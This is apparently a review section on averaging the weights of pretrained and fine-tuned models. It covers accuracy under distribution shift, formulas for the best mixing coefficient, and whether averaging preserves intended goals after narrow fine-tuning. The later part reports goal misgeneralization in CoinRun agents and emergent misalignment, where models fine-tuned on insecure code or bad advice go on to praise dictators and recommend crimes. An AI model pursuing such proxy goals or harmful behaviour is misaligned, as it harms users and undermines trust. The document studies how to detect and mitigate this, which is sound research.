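| α | Mid-sized: ImageNet (%) | Mid-sized: shifts (%) | Large: ImageNet (%) | Large: shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.9 | 60.8 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.3 | 78.9 | 63.3 | 85.1 | 77.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
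| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 87.1 | 74.9 |
| 0.8 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 86.7 | 71.2 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

In the full sweep, the mid-sized model's accuracy peaks at α = 0.65 to 0.75 on ImageNet and at 0.40 on the shifted data. The large model's accuracy peaks at 0.60 to 0.70 on ImageNet and at 0.35 on the shifted data.

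Accuracy changes little near the peaks, so at α = 0.5 both models are less than a point below their best on both ImageNet and the shifts. Choosing α for only one kind of data lowers accuracy more on the other. At α = 0.7, the mid-sized model is 2.9 points below its peak on the shifts. At α = 0.4, it is 2.1 points below its ImageNet peak and no longer beats the fine-tuned model there. For the same size of CLIP, Zhu and colleagues found peaks at 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on the shifts. The exact positions therefore vary between experiments, but the peak on the shifts is again closer to the zero-shot model.

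The average over the shifts hides large differences between the five sets. For the mid-sized model:

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Best α | Accuracy there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 0.65–0.75 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 0.70 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 0.40 | 54.1 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 0.40 | 57.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 0.20–0.30 | 80.1 |
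| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 0.25–0.30 | 54.6 |

ImageNet-V2 counts as shifted data, but its peak is where ImageNet's is. The position of the peak follows the endpoints' accuracies, and a set peaks closer to whichever endpoint does better on it. The same holds across models:

| Model | Zero-shot, shifts (%) | Fine-tuned, shifts (%) | Best α, shifts | Best α, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 84.1 | 76.3 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.50–0.80 |
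| CLIP, large | 73.3 | 68.6 | 0.35 | 0.60–0.70 |
| CLIP, mid-sized | 58.1 | 53.8 | 0.40 | 0.65–0.75 |
| BASIC-M | 74.5 | 73.2 | 0.45 | 0.75–1 |
| ALIGN | 74.6 | 75.0 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.90–0.95 |
| ViT-H (JFT) | 65.3 | 69.8 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.90–1 |

The last model, the only one never trained on captions, learned from JFT-300M, Google's collection of labelled images. From top to bottom, the fine-tuned model goes from 7.8 points worse than the zero-shot model to 4.5 points better, and the best α on the shifted data rises in the same order.

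### What the two-model formula explains

The earlier formula for the best α, which applies to squared error and output averages, can be rearranged as

best α = ½ + (e<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>)/(2D),

where e<sub>0</sub> and e<sub>1</sub> are the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' errors and D is their mean squared disagreement. With equal errors, the best mixture is in the middle. Otherwise it moves toward the better model, and it moves further when the two models disagree less.

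The table sets the earlier example, used here for shifted data, beside a new one for reference data. Both use invented numbers, not measurements of CLIP:

| Data | e<sub>0</sub> | e<sub>1</sub> | Error product c | D | Best α | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.131 |
| Shifted | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.210 |

The zero-shot model is about equally good on both kinds of data. The peak moves mainly because the fine-tuned model's error more than doubles.

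The error grows by D times the squared distance from the best α. At α = 0.40, the reference error is 0.157, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's. At α = 0.78, the shifted error is 0.246, barely lower than the zero-shot model's. At α = 0.6, the reference error is 0.137 and the shifted error is 0.220, both lower than either endpoint's.

The formula also implies that the curve is symmetric around its peak. If the peak is at α = 0.15, the mixture should return to the zero-shot model's accuracy at α = 0.30. BASIC-L peaks between 0.10 and 0.20 and returns to that accuracy at 0.40. The large CLIP peaks at 0.35 and returns to its zero-shot accuracy at 0.80, a little later than the predicted 0.70. This is a weak test, since many smooth curves with one peak look roughly symmetric. A stronger test would need the squared errors and the error product, which accuracies alone don't determine.

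The gap between the peaks doesn't depend on the network being nonlinear in its weights. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer, which makes averaging weights the same as averaging outputs, the large CLIP model's accuracy peaked at a mixing coefficient of 0.80 to 0.95 on ImageNet and 0.50 on the shifted datasets. The mid-sized model's accuracy peaked at 0.90 on ImageNet and 0.35 on the shifted datasets.

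### What features, confidence and regularization add

The formula takes the two errors as given. The other accounts try to explain why fine-tuning changes them differently on different data.

In the feature account, the fine-tuned model gets worse on shifted data because its spurious features stop predicting the label. In the earlier three-class example, the zero-shot model had two invariant and four spurious features, and the fine-tuned model had one invariant and six spurious. As the probability that each spurious link breaks rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the best α falls from 0.43 to 0.40 to 0.31. The peak moves toward the zero-shot model, as expected, but it stays below 0.5, so this example can't produce the peak at 0.70 on ImageNet-V2. For that, fine-tuning would also have to add useful features, such as finer distinctions between classes. The account also doesn't easily explain why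 accuracy on sketches, which break several spurious links at once, peaks at 0.40, well above the peak for ImageNet-R.

The fine-tuned model's overconfidence lowers the best α, but it can explain the gap between the peaks only if it is greater on shifted data, because equal overconfidence everywhere would move the ImageNet peak as well. The mid-sized CLIP peaks at 0.70 on ImageNet and 0.40 on the shifts, which correspond to odds of 2.33 and 0.67 in favour of the fine-tuned model. If confidence were the whole explanation, the fine-tuned model's logits would have to be inflated 3.5 times as much on the shifts as on ImageNet, relative to the zero-shot model's. The formula already includes part of this effect, because a confident wrong answer has a larger squared error than a hesitant one.

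The regularization account also predicts that the best mixture depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. With few examples, the fine-tuned weights are noisy, so the best mixture should stay near θ<sub>0</sub>. With more data, it should move toward θ<sub>1</sub>. Wortsman and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned the final layer on 1 to 50 examples per class, averaging over seven datasets. With one example per class, the zero-shot model beat the fine-tuned one and small values of α worked best, but larger values worked best with more data. The tests used reference data, where noise in fine-tuning affects the best mixture but a shift in the best weights does not.

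The three accounts imply different best values of α after a longer fine-tuning run. Suppose the longer run moves the weights twice as far in the same direction. If the best weights for shifted data stay at the same point on that line, the best α halves. On the confidence account, the best α should fall only to the extent that the logits grow, and recalibrating the fine-tuned model should undo the change. On the feature account, the peak should move only if the extra training changes which features the model uses. Bui and colleagues conjecture that the shape of the curve for their object detectors reflects how far fine-tuning moved the weights, but they did not test this.

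They show that the choice of α also depends on how much accuracy on the fine-tuning task the user is willing to lose. They selected α to recover as much coverage of other objects as possible within a fixed limit on that loss. The average α was 0.85 when the limit was a quarter of a point and 0.64 when it was five points.

### Peaks past the middle, or at an endpoint

If the zero-shot model is weak enough, averaging may not improve on the fine-tuned model at any α. This happened with the CLIP models pretrained on small datasets, whose accuracy on the shifted data rose all the way to α = 1.

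A weak zero-shot model doesn't always move the peak that far, though. On the wildlife photographs from WILDS, the zero-shot model scored 15.1% on reference data and the fine-tuned model 52.1%, but the equal mixture scored 55.8%, matching the score at the best α. Confidence may explain this, because a model that spreads its probability over many classes can have low accuracy without a very large squared error, and it has little influence on the average where the other model is confident.

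The JFT model is a milder case. Its zero-shot classifier, made by matching ImageNet's classes by hand to JFT's 18,000, scored 4.5 points lower than the fine-tuned model on the shifts. Wortsman and colleagues highlight the mixture at α = 0.8, which scored 72.0% on the shifts, compared with 69.8% for the fine-tuned model, and lost only 0.2 points on ImageNet. Accuracy on the shifts peaked at 72.5%, for α from 0.60 to 0.70. The equal mixture scored nearly as well on the shifts (72.1%) but lost 2.5 points on ImageNet, so a larger α was the better compromise for this model.

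One result from speech recognition appears to be a counterexample. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 on 875 hours of Turkish speech and mixed its weights with the original model's at α = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. On held-out broadcast speech, the original model had a word error rate of 20.3% and the fine-tuned model 17.1%. Error rose steadily as the mixture moved toward the original, and no mixture beat the fine-tuned model.

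However, those clips come from a corpus that also supplied training data, so they are close to reference data. The sweep stopped at 0.7, so a peak between 0.7 and 1 would have produced the same steady rise. Several of the image models peak at 0.8 or higher on reference data.

FLEURS, a set of read sentences from a different source, is a better test of shifted data, although its development set was used to decide when to stop training. The error rate there was 8.26% for the original model, 8.34% for the fine-tuned model and 8.32% for the mixture at α = 0.7. When the endpoints are this similar, the formula predicts a dip in error near the middle if the models make different errors, and there is no sign of one at 0.7. But comparisons on this set are uncertain by around 0.3 points, enough to hide a small dip. An earlier fine-tuned model from the same project would have made a more informative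 test. Across 20 conditions with added noise and audio compression, its error rate was 13.5%, against 10.9% for its original model, but Gündüz reports no mixture of those two.

In other cases, the mixture may fail for a different reason. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) introduces a method that fine-tunes CLIP on partly masked images. The paper reports that mixing the resulting model with the zero-shot one raised accuracy on the shifted datasets only for α close to 1, and still lowered it on ImageNet. The proposed explanation is that this training moves the weights out of the basin that contains the pretrained model. If so, the weight average no longer approximates the output average, and the formula doesn't apply.

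*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models tested on preferences unlike those in their training data. For a Llama model, α = 0.75 helped somewhat, but smaller values made the model much worse on both the original and the new preferences. A pretrained language model has not learned to score answers, so moving the weights far back toward it probably removes that ability.

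The best α can also depend on the training method. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics and tested them on seven other benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the average score on those benchmarks from 51.4% to 48.5%, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 52.1%. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's predictions there only about one-thirteenth as much, by their measure. The formula divides the gap in error by the disagreement, so when the disagreement is this small, even a slight advantage for the trained model could put the best α close to 1 or above it, which would move the weights past the trained model. For the model fine-tuned on worked solutions, the formula puts the best α below 0.5.

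### A different best α for each image

The best mixture of the two models differs from image to image, and the accuracy peak for a dataset averages over these differences. For squared error, the best α for the dataset is the mean of the best values for the individual images, weighted by how much the two models disagree on each image. Images on which the models agree therefore have no effect.

Suppose half the images do best at α = 0.9, with a disagreement of 0.1, and the other half at α = 0.2, with a disagreement of 0.3. The best single α for all the images is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2)/0.4 = 0.375. Using a separate α for each half would lower the average error by a further 0.018.

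*DaWin* estimates how much accuracy this costs in CLIP. One of its experiments uses the correct labels to set α for each image:

α(x) = p<sub>1</sub>/(p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>),

where p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are the probabilities that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models give to the correct class. If these are 0.2 and 0.6, α is 0.75. On ImageNet and on every shifted set, the resulting values were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and they leaned in opposite directions on ImageNet and ImageNet-A.

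For a small CLIP (ViT-B/32), average accuracy on the five shifts was:

| Choice of α | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot model (α = 0) | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuned model (α = 1) | 47.1 |
| One α, chosen on ImageNet | 51.0 |
| One α per test set, chosen with its labels | 55.0 |
| One α per image, set with its label | 60.6 |
| One α per image, set without labels | 54.4 |

The 4-point gain from choosing α separately for each test set may come mostly from the gap between the ImageNet peak and the shifted peaks. In the sweep for the mid-sized CLIP, the best α for ImageNet, 0.7, gives 60.6% on the shifted sets. The best single α for the shifted sets gives 63.5%, and a separate α for each gives 63.9%. Differences among the shifted sets therefore account for only 0.4 points of the 3.3-point gain.

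Differences between images within a set matter much more, but 60.6% is not a realistic target because the rule favours whichever model gives the correct class more probability, which requires knowing the label. That figure is also not a strict upper limit, since a different α could be better for some images.

Without labels, DaWin sets α from the entropies H of the two models' predictions:

α(x) = e<sup>−H<sub>1</sub></sup>/(e<sup>−H<sub>0</sub></sup> + e<sup>−H<sub>1</sub></sup>).

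If the zero-shot model's entropy is 0.5 and the fine-tuned model's is 1.5, α is 0.27. Compared with using a single α, this method raised accuracy on shifted data by 2.7 to 3.4 points for three sizes of CLIP and lowered it on ImageNet by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The method also adjusts the coefficients using all of a test set's unlabelled images, so some of the gain may come from a better α for each test set as a whole.

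Using only the lower-entropy model for each image gave the small CLIP 52.9% accuracy on the shifts, and mixing the two models added another 1.5 points. DaWin also needs few distinct mixtures. When it sorted the images into three groups and used one α per group, accuracy on the shifts was within 0.1 points of using a separate α for every image.

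## Whether the accounts predict that intended goals survive narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can change the goals a model pursues as well as its accuracy on shifted data, and accuracy doesn't measure those goals. They matter more than accuracy for a game-playing agent or a general-purpose assistant. An obvious remedy is to average the narrowly tuned model with its better-behaved starting point, to try to keep both the new skill and the old goal. The explanations for the accuracy gain make mostly discouraging predictions about this proposal.

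### Two goals that fit the same training

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training as well as the intended one. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor the intended goal over the proxy.

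Language models have a related problem called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts its discovery by Betley and colleagues in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the fine-tuning data presented the same code as material for a security course.

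*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models tested showed it in both training runs.

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn at least two lessons, to write insecure code or to be an assistant that harms its users. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn the narrow lesson, but the broad one is more stable and efficient. This case resembles CoinRun, except that the training data here are themselves harmful. The tests also record answers to single questions, which are weaker evidence of a goal than an agent's behaviour over a whole level.

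### Averaging runs that learned the same proxy

Suppose several CoinRun agents train in the same way and all learn to run to the end of the level. When the coin is elsewhere, they all make the same mistake, so the error is bias and averaging can't remove it. Averaging couldn't remove the error on ColoredMNIST either, because every run relied on colour. Levels with the coin elsewhere never occur in training, so the CoinRun error counts as support mismatch rather than correlation shift, but both are part of the bias.

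If the runs learn different goals, averaging tends to favour the more common one. So averaging helps only if training tends to produce the intended goal.

There is direct evidence that different fine-tuned models share the problem of emergent misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues) reports that different misaligned models converge on similar internal representations of misalignment. Nadaf compared models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and found that the changes in their internal activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind.

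In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) averaged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice, for both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The mixtures kept 83 to 96% of the broad misalignment expected from linear interpolation between the two models. At equal shares, they kept 95% for Qwen and 92% for Llama. If errors had cancelled, the mixtures should have been much less misaligned than the models they combined. The two models were also trained on different subjects, which should make their errors more diverse than those of repeated runs.

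### One mixing coefficient for the goal and the task

Averaging with the starting model is more promising, because the starting model may lack the proxy. With a single α, the mixture then has to behave like the starting model where the goal matters and like the tuned model on the task. It doesn't have to beat both models on any one test.

Suppose a situation offers two options. The starting model scores the intended option 1 point higher, and the tuned model scores the other option 3 points higher. In an output average, the intended option leads by

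(1 − α) × 1 − α × 3 = 1 − 4α,

so the mixture keeps the intended goal only for α below 0.25. Now suppose that on the task the starting model favours the wrong answer by 1 point and the tuned model the right answer by 1 point. The right answer leads by 2α − 1, so the task needs α above 0.5. No mixture satisfies both requirements.

More generally, let the starting model favour the intended option by a and the tuned model the other option by b. On the task, let the starting model favour the wrong answer by c and the tuned model the right one by d. The goal survives for α below a/(a + b), and the task needs α above c/(c + d). A usable mixture exists only if

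b/a < d/c.

In the example, b/a is 3 and d/c is 1. If the tuned model favoured the right answer by 4 points instead of 1, any α between 0.2 and 0.25 would work. For some α to work, fine-tuning must therefore reverse the starting model's preferences more strongly on the task than on the goal.

Under this condition, the confidence account can contribute little. If overconfidence multiplies all the tuned model's scores by the same factor, b and d grow by that factor too, which doesn't affect whether the inequality holds. Recalibrating the tuned model would then move the range of usable α but couldn't create one. Recalibration could help only if the tuned model were more overconfident about the goal than about the task. Using a separate α for each prompt, as *DaWin* does, would avoid the problem if the models' uncertainty showed which prompts concern the task.

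The shared-feature account gives a similar answer. Suppose both models have a feature that adds 1 point to the intended option, and only the tuned model has a proxy, which adds 4 points to the other option. The margins are again 1 and 3. In the earlier feature model, averaging the weights scales the unshared proxy by α², so the intended option leads by 1 − 4α² and the goal survives up to α = 0.5. However, the new skill is also unshared, so averaging scales it by α² too. The task margin becomes 2α² − 1, and the task needs α above 0.71, so there is still no mixture that keeps both the goal and the skill.

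When both models favour a wrong option, cancellation can help if there are more than two options, the models have learned proxies that favour different wrong ones, and both give some support to the intended one. It can't help if there are only two options. But a fine-tuned model inherits much from the pretrained one, so the two may share a proxy as easily as they share a goal.

The approximation behind weight averaging may also fail when the models rely on very different proxies. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes fine-tuning image networks on pictures with an artificial cue, such as a coloured box. When the cue matched the label perfectly, or when the learning rate was high enough, a loss barrier appeared on the straight path between the original and fine-tuned networks. The two networks also responded differently when the researchers changed the cue. In CoinRun, the match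 is also perfect, because the coin is always at the end of the level. Cancellation requires networks that rely on different cues, but if the networks differ too much, their weight average may perform worse than either.

The geometric accounts are the least helpful. The intended and unintended goals both fit the training data, so low training loss doesn't distinguish them, and a flat region may surround either one. In emergent misalignment, a preference for stable solutions could even favour the broadly misaligned one, which was more stable. Moving toward the centre of many fine-tuned solutions removes the noise of single runs but keeps whatever the runs have in common, including the misalignment.

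### What the starting model must already have

Shrinkage toward the starting weights preserves a goal only if those weights already produce it. The CoinRun agents started from random weights, which had no goal to restore. For a language model, whether the intended goal survives depends on which earlier version supplies θ<sub>0</sub>. An instruction-tuned assistant has been trained to be helpful and harmless, but a raw pretrained model has learned to continue many kinds of text. Hu and colleagues' mixtures became more toxic as they moved toward the pretrained weights.

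*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with the raw pretrained models behind them. Judges scored how harmless the answers to each question were. The typical score usually differed between the two models, so emergent misalignment is not simply a return to the pretrained model. But the questions that drew more harmful answers from one model tended to do so from the other, with an average correlation of about 0.3. This suggests that some of the bad behaviour comes from the pretrained model, so averaging with that model might preserve it.

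Mixing weights also has trouble producing something that neither endpoint has. Zhou and Rodolà tested this on activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. The oracles had to extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. Two oracles with different training each found it at most 9.5% of the time, while an oracle with both kinds of training found it 23.7% of the time. The best weighted merge of the first two found it 12.6% of the time. Weighted sums of the first two oracles' weight changes could account for only 37% of the squared norm of the jointly trained oracle's change. The test measured an ability, not a goal, but the same limit would apply to a goal that only joint training produces.

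### Diluting a misaligned fine-tune

Zhou and Rodolà come closest to testing the proposal itself. They mixed the weight changes of a misaligned model with those of a harmless fine-tuned model, scaled to the same size. Written with α as the misaligned model's share, the broad misalignment that remained was:

| α | Qwen2.5-14B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78 | 77 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 45 |
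| 0.7 | 37 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Misalignment falls much faster than α, as the two-option case predicts if the starting model's good preferences are strong. For example, if the tuned model's preference for the bad option is a third as strong as the starting model's preference for the good one, the averaged model switches to the good option once α falls below 0.75.

The harmful behaviour the models were trained on survived mixing better than broad misalignment did. At α = 0.6, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 37% of its tendency to give such advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Across four misaligned models and seven mixing coefficients, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 cases and significantly worse in none. So b/a tends to be smaller than d/c, and mixing can separate the two behaviours to some extent.

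Averaging only partly separates the narrow behaviour from broad misalignment. On average, the narrow behaviour kept at least half its strength only for α of 0.7 or more, and even at 0.7 the models in the table kept 37% and 19% of their broad misalignment. The narrow behaviour that survives in this experiment is also harmful. Zhou and Rodolà warn that someone who tests a mixture only for broad misalignment may find none, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice.

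A harmless partner differs from the starting model because its own training also changes the mixture. One partner, trained for retrieval and merged without rescaling, removed both the broad and the narrow behaviour when it made up only 10% of the mixture. Zhou and Rodolà also shrank the misaligned change without any partner and report a similar effect, but they give no figures.

Another of their experiments nearly supplies them. They kept a random subset of the entries in the misaligned model's weight change and set the rest to zero. On average, keeping 75% of the entries gives the same weights as α = 0.75, though zeroing entries at random also adds noise.

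| Entries kept at random | Qwen: broad (%) | Qwen: narrow (%) | Llama: broad (%) | Llama: narrow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48 | 67 | 36 | 59 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order is the same as before, but at 50% the narrow behaviour has almost disappeared as well. The noise probably accounts for some of that loss, because keeping the largest 50% of the entries preserved 94% of Qwen's narrow behaviour and 88% of its broad misalignment.

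### Limiting the change during training

Early stopping can succeed where interpolation fails, because it keeps a larger fraction of the fine-tuning weight change in steep directions of the loss than in flat ones. If a model learns the task in steep directions and the misalignment in flat ones, early stopping keeps what the model learned about the task and avoids most of the misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit this pattern. They fine-tuned models on insecure code for about 40 steps and looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code. Misalignment appeared in seven runs. In five of them, this checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task, and the average over all seven was 93%. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 in one run and all of it in the other. For Qwen3-235B,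 the figures were 97% and 75%. They couldn't examine GPT-4o's checkpoints, but lowering its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Other measurements suggest that the two are harder to separate. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and found that broad alignment fell as the training loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. Financial advice may be closer to ordinary conversation than code is. Schreiber and Goldstein also report less separation with medical fine-tuning data.

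Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code raises the relative probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Misbehaviour can still appear only later, because a small change in probability needn't change which answer is most likely. A checkpoint that behaves normally may therefore already have moved toward misalignment.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to limit emergent misalignment during training. One penalizes predictions that differ from the starting model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This method is the most similar to interpolation, because matching the starting model's outputs was equivalent to interpolating in the earlier linear case. Another penalizes changes in the model's internal features. A third mixes 5% harmless conversations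 into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assign especially low probability.

The table averages their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over four harmful datasets: code, legal, medical and security advice. The last column comes from a harmless algebra task in which symbols such as + and × have swapped meanings.

| Training method | Broad misalignment (%) | Narrow harmful behaviour (%) | Swapped algebra (%) |
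|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 |

Penalizing departures from the starting model's predictions removed most of the broad misalignment, as the shrinkage account predicts, but also prevented the model from learning the algebra. That task requires answers that conflict with the starting model's predictions, which makes c large in the condition above. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. How much the penalty impedes learning therefore depends on how strongly the task conflicts with what the model already does.

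The harmless conversations did better because they lowered b, the pull toward bad answers in general, and left d, the pull toward the task, about the same, which no choice of α does. The feature penalty had almost no effect, so closeness to the starting model is not enough by itself. The result also depends on how a method measures closeness and how strongly it enforces it. All these figures come from single runs.

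### Misalignment from a structure the model already had

Nadaf's experiments suggest why broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour are hard to separate. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The difference in the model's internal activations defined a few "persona" directions. Nadaf extracted these directions before any harmful fine-tuning, and the sets largely overlapped across four subjects, including medicine and code.

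Removing these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. A small shared structure therefore seems necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment in this model. But removing it also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, whose score fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that both scores come from the same judgement of alignment, so the measurement itself partly accounts for the second fall. Giving reckless advice on one subject may also be part of the same persona.

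If the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment depend on the same few directions, shrinking the whole weight change weakens both, and a mixture can show one without the other only if they appear at different fractions of that change. Averaging also can't remove the structure, because the starting model already contains it, but it may leave it inactive.

Nadaf's edits to finished models show that inactivity can be misleading. One edit removed the persona directions from part of the model's weights. Injecting the same directions into the activations then brought misalignment back at the same dose as before, and about 97% of the structure had formed again in the space the edit had cleared. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it from a misaligned model did not reduce the broad misalignment. These results come from one model, and Nadaf did not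 test interpolation.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a more selective edit that uses two small fine-tuned models, one trained to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite. The difference between their weight changes gives a direction for that behaviour, which can be added to or subtracted from another model's weights. This reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the two-option case, such an edit could lower b without lowering d, as the selected training data did. That requires a direction that affects the unwanted behaviour and little else, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes that safety has directions of its own.

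### Accuracy, refusals and goals

A model can retain its accuracy, its refusals, or its intended goals after fine-tuning, and retaining one is weak evidence that it has retained the others. It retains accuracy if it still answers questions correctly, and refusals if it still declines harmful requests. It retains its goals if it still pursues them in situations where pursuing a proxy would lead to different behavior, including when nobody asks for anything harmful.

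Most of the evidence for averaging concerns accuracy. The best-known example in language models is *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), by Lin, Lin and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people prefer. The alignment tax is the resulting loss of other abilities, such as reading comprehension and translation. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between human preference and these abilities than the other methods they compared. Using different mixing coefficients for different layers improved the trade-off further.

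In that case, the starting model has the abilities and the tuned model has the preferred behaviour, so a step toward θ<sub>0</sub> gives up some alignment to recover accuracy. The proposal for narrow fine-tuning needs the preferred behaviour to be in the starting model and the abilities in the tuned one. An α that suits one purpose can also be wrong for the other. Hu and colleagues report that the accuracy of larger models isn't very sensitive to the exact α, yet giving the base model a 10% weight in the average was enough to undo most of the reduction in toxicity.

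Refusals are easier to restore when the starting model is a safety-trained assistant, and some methods average a fine-tuned model with such an assistant to restore them. But refusal tests only count how often a model declines harmful requests. A model could pass them and still make harmful suggestions when asked an ordinary question, such as what to do when bored, which is the kind of question that exposes emergent misalignment.

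Reward models are more relevant to goals, because their scores determine what another model learns to pursue. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports how well interpolated reward models predicted which of two answers people preferred. Each fine-tuned model learned from a smaller model's judgements on one dataset, and each figure below for accuracy under distribution shift is an average over two other datasets. Random guessing would score 50%.

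| α | Llama, HelpSteer3: source | Shifted | Qwen, HelpSteer3: source | Shifted | Llama, RAIL: source | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 90.2 | 83.4 |
| 0.75 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 69.5 | 61.4 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| 0.25 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 57.9 | 57.7 |

Interpolation improved predictions on the shifted data in one of the three cases, by 1.6 points, and worsened them in the other two. At α = 0.25, all three models performed close to chance. This fits the shrinkage account, because the starting model had not learned to score answers. Keeping the model's internal representations near their original values during training worked better, reaching 77.6% on the source data and 66.5% on the shifted data in the first case.

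Even that method fell 5.5 points short, on average, of a model trained on correct labels from each shifted dataset. Training on correct labels from the source dataset left nearly the same gap, 5.2 points. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the source data, which don't specify the preferences that the other datasets test. Mixing in a model that also lacks those preferences can't supply them.

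CoinRun has an advantage over all these tests, because moving the coin forces the agent to choose between the two goals. Tests of language models usually show only that bad behaviour is absent on a fixed list of prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave their early-stopped models adversarial prompts. On these, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated about as much as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B, which had seemed safe on the ordinary prompts, behaved like the fully misaligned model.
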